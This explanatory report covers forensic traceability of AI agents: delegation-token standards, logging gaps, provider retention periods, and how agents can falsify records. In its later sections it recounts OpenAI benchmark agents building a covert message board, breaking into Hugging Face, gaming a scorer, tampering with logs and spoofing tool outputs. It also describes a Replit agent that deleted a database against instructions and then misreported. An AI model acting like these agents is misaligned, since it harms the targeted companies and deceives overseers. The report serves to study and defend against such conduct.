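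An earlier survey had a stricter question. In Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all environments. Another 46% could do so only in some, 9% couldn't at all, and 16% were unsure. Strata Identity, another seller of identity software, sponsored the survey, which had 285 respondents in September and October 2025, according to a Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026). The 28% is close to the 25% who strongly agreed in the later survey, so that survey's much larger figure of 69% is probably due in large part to people who "somewhat" agreed.

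Sponsors can also restate a finding in stronger terms later. According to the press release, 44% of organisations use or plan to use static keys for their agents. Strata reports on its website that 44% "use" them and that 35% rely on shared service accounts. The 35% may also include organisations that only plan to do so.

Postman, which makes software for building programming interfaces, surveyed a much larger sample of nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives. Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* reports that agents were already using the live interfaces of a quarter of their organisations. Roughly 30% allowed agents to share credentials with other software, and roughly 40% had yet to decide how agents should log in and identify themselves. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives matching figures for the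 use of live interfaces and for organisations undecided about how agents should log in.

Arkose Labs, a fraud prevention company, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026 and found that only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident (Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). Arkose also examined agents' visits to websites and found that 97.7% of the sessions it classified as legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented.

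Websites can also have trouble identifying the agents that visit them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public sources to document 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The signature lets a website confirm that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but it doesn't establish which user was behind it. The Index didn't test the agents, and developers may do more than they document.

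### Proposed remedies and where they fail

Most proposals build on OAuth because many services already use it, but it fits agents badly. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, points out that OAuth 2.0 assumes a person who is present to give consent and a single hop from one program to one service. Developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged either let the agent reuse the person's token, which is impersonation, or give the agent a static key with broad access. The invented company's request passes through four hops, and the clerk is present only for the first.

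A 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, addresses impersonation by agents with an "on-behalf-of" flow. In this flow, an agent exchanges the user's token for one that identifies both of them. According to *AI Identity*, this closes only one of the gaps. It works well for one person and one agent, but when that agent hands work to another, the second agent needs a token too, and services need an agreed way to read the chain of delegation.

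*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes giving agents something like the ID token that OpenID Connect, a login standard, already issues for people. A service could then check who the agent is and who delegated authority to it. The paper also suggests that a user with several agents could set the rules for all of them in one place. The token would help the invented company connect the clerk with the seventh database agent. It wouldn't do much to show whether the clerk had authorised this deletion, unless the recorded permission was far narrower than "may delete customer records".

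*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires a service to validate every step of the delegation chain, whereas RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as background information. It also forbids any step from giving an agent more permissions than its delegator had. This addresses what OWASP calls a confused deputy, where someone tricks an agent into using privileges that the user lacks. In the invented company, every clerk can in effect borrow the full rights of the service account. Under OIDC-A, a clerk who could change only one customer's records couldn't have passed on the right to delete 600 people's. A manager with access to the whole table could have, though, and the chain would then be valid even if an agent had misread the request.

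The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on the problem. In *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's cybersecurity blog, Fisher (2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation. NIST's cybersecurity centre also has a project on the identity of software and AI agents. According to *AI Identity*, the project treats the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a barrier to adoption by companies. That seems right, and until there is a standard format, two companies whose agents work together may each keep a good chain that the other's software can't read.

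*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produced RFC 8693, is meant to fill part of this gap. McGuinness finds that existing specifications represent actors inconsistently and give servers no way to signal which fields they support. The draft separates three identities that developers often confuse: the registered application, the person who authorises the action and the actor that carries it out. It also proposes a field for the kind of actor, which could distinguish an agent from a person, and rules for how services process the fields. But this is one person's proposal, and the April version expired on 1 November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that the IETF's San Francisco meeting that month included a session on agents, delegation and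 traceability, so an agreed standard may be some way off.

All of these designs can fail at the last hop. Suppose the seventh database agent presents the database tool with a delegation token that correctly identifies both the agent and the clerk. The tool checks that the clerk may delete records, ignores the actor field and logs only "clerk17", so the log entry looks like impersonation. Or the tool might accept the token but then use the shared service account to log in to an older database that accepts only passwords. The database's log line is then the same as before, and the investigators are back to 360 pairs unless the tool kept its own record. RFC 8693 defines the actor field but doesn't require services to log it. A company that adopts delegation tokens should therefore check what the final system logs, and include a session identifier if the log can't hold the whole chain.

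A delegation chain also doesn't help when an agent can bypass it. The PocketOS agent didn't need delegated authority because it found a long-lived token that worked for anyone who presented it. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's newer connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. McGuinness's draft would tie a token to a particular sender, so a copied token would be useless on its own. Either measure would make bypassing the chain harder, but only if the company also finds and revokes every old token, since an agent could use a single one left in a forgotten file.

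A complete chain shows every service in it which person asked for what. Flanagan asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for, a reasonable concern when a chain crosses several companies. RFC 8693 recommends including as little personal data as necessary and allows a pseudonym in place of the user's name. The database's log might then contain "user-8841" instead of the clerk's address. The company could still identify the clerk from a list that links pseudonyms to people, but it would have to keep that list for at least as long as the log.

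## Records that were never written or have expired

A delegation token helps investigators only if some system logged its contents and still has the log. Evidence can be missing even if nobody deliberately deleted it. The software may have no code to record an event, or may record the event but not the input that led to it. A model provider may withhold part of the model's reasoning, and routine clean-up may delete all of these records before anyone notices the harm.

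### Files that Copilot read without a trace

A program writes a log entry only where a developer has added code to do so, often called a logging hook. Microsoft says its system automatically logs interactions with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, for customers who have auditing switched on. When Copilot summarises a file, the audit log should show that it opened the file on the user's behalf. Until August 2025, Copilot sometimes failed to log which files it had read.

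Zack Korman found the gap on 4 July 2025 while testing a product feature that relied on these entries. The security training company Pistachio was developing the feature and published his account, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He explains that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, Copilot read the file but the log didn't show it. This could also happen by chance. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

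Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower gap than Korman does. It says the audit event existed but lacked the file's name, whereas Korman called the log "empty". On either description, an investigator couldn't have learned from the audit log which file Copilot had read. The site tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it, and the audit record listed the files. The test is good evidence that the fix works, but it came too late to reproduce the fault. The evidence for the fault is Korman's account, Bargury's earlier disclosure, and Microsoft's decision to rate the problem "important" and repair it.

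The repair presumably left older entries as they were. Korman reports that Microsoft had no plans to tell customers, so a company looking into a leak from early 2025 might not know that its log has gaps. It could wrongly take the lack of an entry as evidence that nobody had used Copilot to read the leaked file.

### Disk images of an OpenClaw assistant

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined what OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, leaves behind on a computer. People run OpenClaw on their own machines and instruct it through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can send emails, control a browser, manage a calendar, run shell commands and hand parts of a task to temporary subagents.

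The researchers read the source code to find where OpenClaw might store data, then installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian Linux 13. They carried out one action at a time, such as installing the assistant, sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent. After each action they saved an image of the whole disk and used software to compare it with the previous one. The comparison listed every file that OpenClaw or the operating system had created, deleted, renamed or modified, as well as changed timestamps. After filtering out the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed or sent.

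Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. Gruber and Hilgert sort it into five categories, which they call planes:

| Plane | What it covers | Examples from OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the model arrived at its actions | Reasoning text and changes of model in session transcripts |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and could do | Settings and their backups, persona files, provider credentials |
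| Knowledge and recall | What the agent had accumulated | Daily memory files, a profile of the user, a search database |
| Communication | Who exchanged what with the agent, and how | Messages, attachments, channel settings |
| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls and results, scheduled tasks and their run logs, a register of subagents |

The session transcripts were the richest source and contributed to all five planes. Each tool call has an identifier that also appears with its result, so an investigator can match the arguments to the output. For a Telegram message, the transcript can include the sender's display name, username and numeric ID. If the invented company's agents had kept transcripts like these, the team could probably have traced the delete command to a request, at least within one agent's session.

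Gruber and Hilgert tested whether the five planes were enough by sorting the findings of two earlier forensic studies into them, one on Microsoft's multi-agent framework AutoGen and one on the ChatGPT mobile app. Every AI-specific finding fitted, but this is fairly weak support because the categories are broad and the researchers didn't examine either system themselves. The empty categories are more useful, because they show that the AutoGen study recovered no reasoning traces and no structured record of actions. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging, but the investigators also hadn't treated reasoning traces or action records as kinds of evidence to look for. A checklist with five headings at least prompts an investigator to ask whether a heading is empty because the software kept no record or because nobody looked for one.

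The study covers one version on one operating system and leaves out memory and network traffic. Gruber and Hilgert also didn't test how long the evidence survives in practice, although the code sets some of the limits.

### The model's input

For each request, OpenClaw assembles the model's input from standing instructions, persona files, memory, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. The version in the study didn't save the assembled input. Most of the source material stayed on disk, but it kept changing. The user profile, for instance, grows as the agent learns about the user's projects and preferences, so the copy on disk a month after an incident may contain facts that the model didn't have at the time.

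An investigator can recover some of the earlier state. When the agent reads or edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and its content. If the user changed a memory file in a text editor, however, the transcript does not record the change. Dated backups of the settings show roughly which configuration applied. OpenClaw sometimes saves a list of the files it inserted into the prompt, with their lengths, but the list may reflect only the latest state. In long conversations, OpenClaw replaces earlier messages in the model's input with a summary, and the transcript marks where this happened.

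Running the task again doesn't recover the input either. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated a request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check periodically. Gruber and Hilgert attribute the differences to changing responses from outside services, as well as the randomness and varying inputs that the five governments' agencies warn about. Files such as settings and credentials stayed the same, but tool choices, reasoning and the agent's own memory entries varied. Without the original input, it is hard to tell whether the agent made a bad decision or a reasonable one based on bad information.

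Any application can save what it sends to a language model, so the loss wasn't inherent in the technology. OpenClaw has since added a recorder that does this. OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles* describes it as a "flight recorder" that captures the prompt, the system prompt and the tools sent to the model, and exports them in redacted form. According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the routine diagnostics measure the size and timing of each request and response but don't capture the text. An investigator with only those measurements could learn that the model had received 40 kilobytes of input, but not whether it included the instruction to delete only duplicates.

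### Summaries instead of reasoning

An application can save only the reasoning that the model's provider sends it. Gruber and Hilgert found that some models return their full reasoning as text, while the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return a summary and an encrypted "thought signature" that an investigator can't read. They trace this practice to a trend during 2025. They don't discuss the providers' motives, but one is probably to stop competitors from training their own models on full reasoning traces.

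The researchers found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive. They couldn't compare them with the full reasoning, so they could judge how useful the summaries seemed but not what was left out. A summary may also drop part of the reasoning text, which may itself omit something that influenced the action.

Suppose the full reasoning of the seventh database agent in the invented company included the sentence "the filter for duplicates returned an error, so I will run the command without it". A summary might reduce this to "deleting the requested records". If the company received only the summary, it could save all of it and still lack the sentence that explained the deletion.

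### Clean-up after an hour, a day or a month

OpenClaw's runtime logs are separate from its transcripts. They record the start and end of each tool call, and sometimes the set of tools offered to the model, which helps in reconstructing the model's input. In the version that Gruber and Hilgert studied, the software deleted log files more than 24 hours old whenever the logger started or someone changed its configuration. The 24-hour limit was fixed in the code. An owner who noticed something wrong on Wednesday and restarted the assistant could therefore have destroyed Monday's log. The limit was still in OpenClaw's documentation in July 2026.

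The register of subagents could lose its entries even sooner. Depending on the clean-up setting, OpenClaw removed an entry as soon as the subagent finished, or kept it only until a deadline, by default 60 minutes after its creation. The main agent's transcript still contains the tool call that started the subagent, including the task, and the subagent's own transcript often remains on the disk, so the loss matters most when those transcripts are incomplete.

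Later versions of OpenClaw store sessions in a database and have more elaborate retention rules. According to OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention*, the default is to remove the sessions of isolated scheduled runs from the store after 24 hours and to keep the history of finished runs for seven days. After 30 days without activity, OpenClaw archives most ordinary conversations but deletes the entries of subagents and other automated work. The shortest limits therefore apply to work that people may not have been watching and may take longest to notice.

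Each agent has a default storage limit of 10 gigabytes as well as a time limit, and the software starts removing the oldest archives when the agent exceeds it. A busy agent may therefore lose records earlier than a quiet one with the same settings.

### How long model providers keep prompts and responses

If an organisation hasn't kept its agents' traces, the model provider may have a copy of the prompts and responses. OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for use of its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, and these logs may include prompts and responses. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* states that the company usually deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its newer *API and data retention* states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except with certain models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* currently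 lists these as versions 5 to 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

Google has different rules for its two main routes to Gemini. *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API for developers. *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* covers Google Cloud, which logs prompts to most of Google's own models only if automated classifiers flag something suspicious. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

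| Service | What the provider keeps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's Responses API, with storage on | Response data | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days |
| Anthropic API, other models | No conversation content by default | Deletion within 30 days under the general policy |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Session transcripts | Until the customer deletes them |
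| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days (as of February 2026) |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts flagged as suspicious | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from OpenAI and Anthropic | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a provider that deletes a log after two days still complies with its policy. An investigator can plan with more confidence around the rows with "at least", the Gemini API's fixed 55 days, and the transcripts of Anthropic's hosted agents, which last until the customer deletes them. Providers also keep most of these records to look for misuse, and a customer may not be able to get them for its own investigation. Even a complete copy would cover only the exchange with the model, so it would include the model's request to delete records but probably not the database's log of what the command did.

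Some customers sign zero-retention agreements because they handle medical, financial or other confidential data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under such an agreement, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request. AWS's *Data retention* describes a similar mode for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies. In these cases, only the customer has records. If those contain just an agent's name and the length of each run, as an OpenTelemetry trace can, nobody has the text that led to an action.

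Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag them, and several OpenAI features, including its interface for agents, can still store data. A company therefore needs to check each feature its agents use, both to find evidence and to know what confidential material the provider still holds.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether safety requires retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report that calls 30-day retention "essential" for stopping sophisticated attacks that span several requests. OpenAI agrees that some risks appear only across several interactions, and gives the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. But it has developed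 automated monitoring, Private Safety Processing, that looks for such patterns without giving its staff access to the text. In the zero-retention version, the text stays in storage the customer controls. Anthropic is introducing a comparable option.

Either arrangement could help with traceability, because the customer would have the text and could set its own rules for using it. But both companies designed these systems to detect misuse, so a customer who wants to investigate an agent's mistakes should check that the text is kept long enough and includes an identifier linking it to the agent's tool calls.

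### The retention condition

Three periods determine whether a log still exists when investigators need it. Let R be the retention period, D the time from the action to the discovery of the harm, and P the time from the discovery until a preservation order takes effect. A preservation order is an instruction to suspend routine deletion of particular records. The log survives if:

R > D + P

If the 600 records in the invented company had belonged to dormant customers, the deletion might have gone unnoticed for 45 days. The company keeps its logs for 30 days, so the log of the deletion would have expired 15 days before anyone knew they needed it. The condition would then fail whatever the value of P, because even an instant preservation order would have come too late.

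If the order takes three days, the company needs logs that last more than 45 + 3 = 48 days. With the existing 30-day logs, someone would have to discover the deletion in less than 27 days. The same 48 days can be compared with other retention periods:

| Retention period | Example | State of the record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | OpenClaw's runtime logs | Gone 44 days before discovery |
| 7 days | OpenClaw's history of scheduled runs | Gone 38 days before discovery |
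| 30 days | The invented company's logs | Gone 15 days before discovery |
| 55 days | Prompts sent to the Gemini API | Preserved with 7 days to spare |
| 180 days | Microsoft's audit logs for other companies' AI applications | Preserved with 132 days to spare |

The condition applies to each record separately. If the company kept the database's account log for a year and the agents' traces for 30 days, it would still know on day 48 that the service account had deleted 600 rows, but not which agent had sent the command. The useful value of R is therefore the shortest retention period among the records the investigation needs.

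Some of those records may be older than the harmful action. If an agent copied a misleading instruction into its memory 20 days before it deleted the records, the log of that earlier step must be kept for more than 20 + 45 + 3 = 68 days. This especially concerns assistants like OpenClaw, which carry memory from one session to the next.

P is easy to underestimate because several parties may hold the records. The invented company would have to contact its database administrator, the people who run the agents, possibly a monitoring vendor and the model provider, and the slowest of them determines how much survives. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* states that the change applies only to later requests, so a company can't recover an earlier conversation by switching off zero retention after the discovery.

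Nobody knows D in advance, but a company can estimate it from past incidents or from how often someone checks the data. Keeping all logs forever would satisfy the condition, but it would take more storage and leave more personal data to protect. Office 365 for IT Pros adds a legal risk raised by the law firm Redgrave. If records show that Copilot opened certain files, the other side in a lawsuit could demand them. A company that wants to keep fewer logs could check its data more often. If the invented company compares its customer table with a backup once a quarter, a deletion could go unnoticed for 92 days, and with three days for the order, its logs would have to last more than 95 days. With a weekly comparison, keeping logs for more than ten days would be enough to cover the deletion itself.

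## Records that were deleted or falsified

Keeping a log long enough doesn't help if an agent, or an attacker who controls one, can change the log. Suppose the invented company's database agents can write to the file that stores human approvals. After the 600 customer records are deleted, the safety team finds an approval for the deletion in that file. The entry would look the same whether a human gave the approval or the agent added it.

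### How much a writable record can prove

The strength of the approval entry as evidence depends on how much likelier it is to exist if a human approved the deletion than if nobody did:

L = P(entry | a human approved) / P(entry | nobody approved)

Suppose that only humans can write to the file, that 99% of real approvals end up in it, and that 1% of unapproved deletions get an entry by mistake. Then L = 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, and a team that started with even odds should be 99% sure that a human approved the deletion. If the agents can write to the file, and would add an entry for half of unapproved deletions, L = 0.99 / 0.5 ≈ 2, and the team should be only about 66% sure.

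These numbers are made up, and a real team would struggle to estimate how often an agent would add a false approval. Entries that count against the agent keep more of their value as evidence, because an agent trying to complete its task has an obvious reason to fake a missing approval but little reason to invent a record of its own mistake.

### Deletion, alteration, false entries and false reports

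The ways in which an agent can mislead an investigator leave different traces:

| What the agent does | Example from the invented company | Trace it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a record | It removes the delete command from its execution trace | A gap in the numbering or times; a matching line in the database's account log |
| Alters a record | It changes "600 rows" to "6 rows" | A later modification time; a conflict with a backup or with the table itself |
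| Creates a false entry | Its trace shows a harmless query at 10:42, when it really ran the delete command | A conflict with the command's effects; signs of preparation earlier in the trace |
| Gives the user a false report | It tells the clerk that it removed only duplicates | Intact logs that contradict it |

A deletion is easiest to find when another system kept its own record of the same action. If the agent's trace was the only record and its entries were not numbered, the deletion may leave no evidence.

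Protecting a log against later changes doesn't reveal entries that were false when written. A hash chain, for example, links log entries so that a later change to one becomes detectable, but it would also preserve a false entry. To check an entry, the investigator has to compare it with something outside the log, such as the number of rows left in the customer table.

A false report to the user is the easiest of these to expose, because the logs may be complete and correct. But someone has to read them, and a user who was told that the job went well has no reason to.

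### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to use an internal store of software packages as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July they posted more than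 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR. It states that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and had also found the same account and the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The match is strong evidence against falsification, since a false entry in one company's records would have needed a matching one in the other's.

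OpenAI could have found the message board sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert on 27 June led responders to an earlier version of the board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Somebody read the record but didn't recognise how serious it was.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without solving it. They mistakenly concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed, but this belief led many of them to try to make the record look legitimate. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their logs. Earlier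 estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the scorer, never a human. They also did not try to disguise their reasoning traces, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read them. This suggests that the records most at risk are those an agent expects will determine whether it succeeds. In the invented company, that would be the approval file.

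Many agents edited log files that they could reach from inside their containers, the isolated environments in which they ran. The edits didn't affect the transcripts METR later read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But some agents also made the system return false outputs for their commands, and these appeared in the transcripts because they were already false when recorded.

### The records METR received

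OpenAI gave METR a copy of the message board and a set of agents' transcripts. The copy's roughly 1.2 million entries made up only about 70,000 messages and files, because most entries were fragments of some 6,000 files. Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. OpenAI had found 1,196 of them with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The others came from an earlier selection of about 285 transcripts, some of which the later search also found.

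METR used messages from the board to test whether its transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. The search found the action for 93 messages. For another six it found the probable sender but not the action, and for one it found nothing. METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. Some of the missing activity was lost when container resets wiped an agent's recent history, and some because transcripts ended too early.

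This is a good test of whether actions are missing from the records, and other investigators could use it wherever two systems record the same events. It can't show whether the records are accurate. It also covers only sent messages, so it would miss anything harmful an agent did without mentioning it on the board.

Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the cluster that ran it. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but no successful ones, and considers it unlikely that anyone made significant changes. However, METR had no transcripts from 19 July, when such changes would have been easiest.

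Names on the board weren't reliable either, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent announced that it had accidentally impersonated another. METR didn't know at first whether a name always referred to the same agent. It became more confident only when it could trace almost any message to its sender's transcript.

### False outputs in at least 96 transcripts

METR found clear evidence of false outputs, which it calls "spoofed" tool calls, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators, gives the same figure.

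The 7% is the share of transcripts that contained at least one false output. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the share of false tool calls was presumably far smaller. The 1,300 transcripts also came almost entirely from agents that had used the board, where techniques for falsifying outputs circulated, so the share of agents that falsified outputs was probably much lower among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

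To find these cases, METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every part of every transcript, list the entries in which an agent tried to tamper with its record, and rate their importance. AI agents then followed up on the results. In one transcript, a command should have printed the word "REAL" and then paused. Instead, the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause. Immediately afterwards, the agent welcomed the test's success in its reasoning. Another agent ran a command that should have created a file, but no file appeared. Agents' preparations for tampering were usually visible earlier in the same transcript.

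All the false outputs that METR found were small, obvious tests like these. It looked for subtler ones and for agents that had falsified many outputs to reach a goal, and found neither. METR concedes that a good enough falsification might be undetectable from the transcript, but argues that agents would probably have produced some intermediate cases before they could conceal one perfectly. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the search being able to recognise those cases. The search missed some known examples, including one by the agent that founded the board, so METR treats 96 as a minimum.

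METR is similarly cautious about whether any agent edited its transcript after the event. It found many attempts and no successes up to 13 July, but notes that a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. Some agents aimed to trigger a container reset that would wipe the incriminating part of their history. METR's confidence that no agent succeeded comes mainly from the message board, where the agents recorded a long series of failures.

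OpenAI's report states that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which seems to contradict METR. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI means only that no agent changed an entry after the system had stored it. But METR guesses that a scorer, had there been one, would have read the same transcripts METR did, and OpenAI doesn't identify the logs it means. For the transcripts, METR's account is more convincing because it includes a count and specific examples.

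### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI hosted METR's investigation, set its scope and had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. People could reasonably disagree about how independent the result can be.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The official scope ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the investigation effectively covered about a week. The investigation left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators couldn't run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts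 from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others.

METR states, however, that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI told the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign otherwise. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

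METR's statement about redaction deserves some weight, because METR could have refused to sign it. But the statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not data that METR never received. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

OpenAI originally planned to give METR two days of access. After the second visit, a check by OpenAI suggested that the 285 or so transcripts provided so far held only about 30% of the relevant activity. METR received the larger set on the third visit and only then discovered the false outputs, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the investigation had ended as planned, METR would probably have published a report that treated every recorded output as true. OpenAI deserves credit for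 extending the access, but it was free not to.

The OpenAI and METR reports both conclude that the agents rarely tried to deceive human reviewers. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work informed its analysis, and METR had heard the same impression from OpenAI's researchers. The reports also differ on some details, such as how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. METR describes two, while OpenAI reports 14. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreed scope of METR's work.

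Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the agents' prompt and contains no code or real messages from the board. METR's report, however, reproduces many messages and describes the main instruction, which was to use only one specified weakness for each task. More may come out through the courts or regulators. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked the company to preserve documents.

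Some of METR's uncertainty comes from the records themselves, some from restricted access, and some from neither:

| Limit | Cause | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents falsified some outputs | Bad records | Whether subtler falsifications went unnoticed |
| Resets and early endings removed some activity | Bad records | What some agents did in the missing periods |
| Agents could have changed the board before OpenAI copied it | Bad records | Whether the copy is complete and unaltered |
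| METR had one transcript from before 6 July and none from 19 July | Restricted access | How the behaviour developed, and whether agents edited logs later |
| The transcripts had no times for individual actions | Restricted access | Which agent first falsified an output |
| AI agents did most of the reading | Too much text for six days | Whether their summaries were accurate and fair |

The distinction matters because someone can still lift a restriction on access. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when METR asked, so more exact times evidently exist, although the company said reconstructing them all wasn't feasible in the time available. METR estimated the rest from moments when an agent had happened to see a clock. In tests, half of its estimates were within about 12 seconds of the actual time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

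The messages from before 6 July are another example. OpenAI told METR that switching to a new package store on that day had wiped the board. But OpenAI's report states that the company preserved the old store's data, and the report gives dates for individual messages from May and June. At least some of the earlier messages therefore appear to have survived, and a later investigation with a wider scope could ask for them, which is not possible when an output was already false when the system recorded it.

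The last row of the table raises a different concern because METR did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught it overlooking a large amount of data in one case and inventing differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the description "isolated diagnostics", the analysis didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies, but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

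### Explanations after the event

An investigator can also ask the agent what happened, though its answer may be wrong. In the July 2025 incident from OWASP's catalogue, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The agent wrote that it had "panicked". Lemkin said on X that it also produced the false test results and told him he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.

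Rerunning the tests exposes false test results, and the rollback disproved the agent's claim that the data was lost. That claim may have been an ordinary error, since the agent might not have known what the rollback function could do, but Lemkin could have lost his data if he had believed it. No record could confirm that the agent panicked. "Panic" describes a human state of mind, and the agent may have used the word because people often explain mistakes that way.

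An agent's explanation, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession", is therefore testimony. The model has no stored account of the computation that selected the delete command, so it writes the explanation from the conversation so far, any logs in its input and the wording of the question. An accusing question makes an apology likely, whatever caused the deletion.

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident didn't know their own history. After a container reset, one agent found its own messages on the board, and its reasoning shows that it didn't remember sending them. The agent that founded the board believed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but METR traced the others' activity there back to the founder's first message. If an investigator had asked the founder how the board began, it could have given a sincere answer that left out its own part.

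An investigator can test how much an agent's explanation of a deletion adds to the logs by giving the same logs to a fresh copy of the model, telling it that it carried out the deletion, and asking why. If the copy's answer is as detailed and plausible as the original agent's, the original explanation probably contains nothing that the model couldn't have inferred from the logs.

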